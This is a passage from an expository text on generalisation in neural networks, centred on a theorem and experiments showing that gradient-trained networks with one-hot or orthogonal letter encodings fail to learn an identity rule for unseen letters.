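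Whether parity can be learned depends heavily on the learner. Suppose a class contains the parities of all subsets of 100 bits, and each takes up an equal share of the box. Then C is 100 bits, so the Bayesian learner's total error is at most 100 bits over any number of examples. *Proof idea* cites parity as something that Bayesian learning can learn and gradient descent can't.

### A rule that the encoding makes unlearnable

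Most people who learn that AA, GG and LL are good words and that AG, LM and GL are bad will immediately call YY good and YZ bad. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) prove in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* that under some encodings, a broad class of networks trained by gradient descent can't make this distinction.

Let L(S, x) be the rating that a network trained on S gives to x, and let τ be a transformation of the inputs. The theorem has two conditions. Applying τ to the training set must leave it unchanged, and applying τ to both the training set and the test input must leave the rating unchanged. Then

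L(S, τ(x)) = L(τ(S), τ(x)) = L(S, x),

so the network gives x and τ(x) the same rating.

Here τ swaps Y and Z in the second position, which turns YY into YZ and leaves a training set without Y or Z unchanged. Suppose E is a one-hot encoding, in which each letter has its own coordinate in each position, so a word is a list of 52 numbers, two of them 1 and the rest 0. The coordinates for Y and Z are 0 in every training example, so the examples never change the weights attached to them. Those weights keep their random initial values, or shrink towards 0 under weight decay. Either way, their distribution is the same for Y and Z, so the ratings of YY and YZ also have the same distribution. One network may rate YY higher than YZ by chance, but training doesn't make this more likely than the reverse.

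The class has the capacity to implement the rule. If u and v are the one-hot codes of the two letters, then the sum of ReLU(uᵢ + vᵢ − 1) over all 26 coordinates is 1 for identical letters and 0 for different ones. Gradient descent doesn't find this network because networks that are wrong about Y and Z fit the examples equally well.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested three encodings: the one-hot code, random vectors at right angles to one another, and a "distributed" code that sets 3 of 26 bits to 1 for each letter. The training set contained the 24 words from AA to XX and 48 random words with two different letters. They trained networks with one to three hidden layers of 256 neurons for 5,000 passes through the data, and repeated each experiment 40 times.

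The networks with two or three hidden layers learned the training words nearly perfectly, while those with one layer did less well. With the one-hot and right-angled codes, their ratings of words with Y and Z showed no discernible pattern. With the distributed code, they generalised partially, rating YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, gave similar results, but the distributed code helped them much less. The experiments went beyond the theorem's assumptions, because the theorem requires a differentiable loss and ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

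The distributed code probably helps because letters share coordinates. With 24 training letters, only about 5% of the coordinates are 0 for all of them, so training adjusts most of the weights that Y and Z use. The code doesn't compute the answer, since E encodes each letter separately and can't compare two letters. If the 26 codes are linearly independent, the class doesn't gain capacity either, because different first-layer weights could undo the change of code. Two encodings can therefore give a class the same capacity but lead training to produce different networks.

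The theorem also gives a weaker result for other codes, as long as some directions in the input space are at right angles to all the encoded training letters. If α and β are vectors of equal length in such directions, the network can't distinguish (α, α) from (α, β). Brugiapaglia and colleagues concede that these vectors may not encode any letters, in which case the network fails on inputs that aren't part of the problem.

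*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) made an earlier form of this argument and found the same limitation in feedforward networks with any number of hidden layers. It lists several ways around the problem, such as building in a copying operation or making connections share weights. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) studies a related task, copying binary numbers. If all the training examples are even, the last digit is always 0, and standard feedforward networks ordinarily fail on odd numbers. The paper likewise modifies the architecture, to exploit the structure that the digit positions share.

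D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli (2023), in *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning*, extended the theorem to graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. When the letter codes are at right angles, these networks can't generalise the rule to unseen letters either. The paper also has a positive result for graphs made of two cycles, where the task is to tell whether the cycles have the same length. D'Inverno and colleagues describe graph networks as "capable" of learning this task, but their proof shows only that a suitable network exists. They use experiments to investigate how far trained networks fall short of it.
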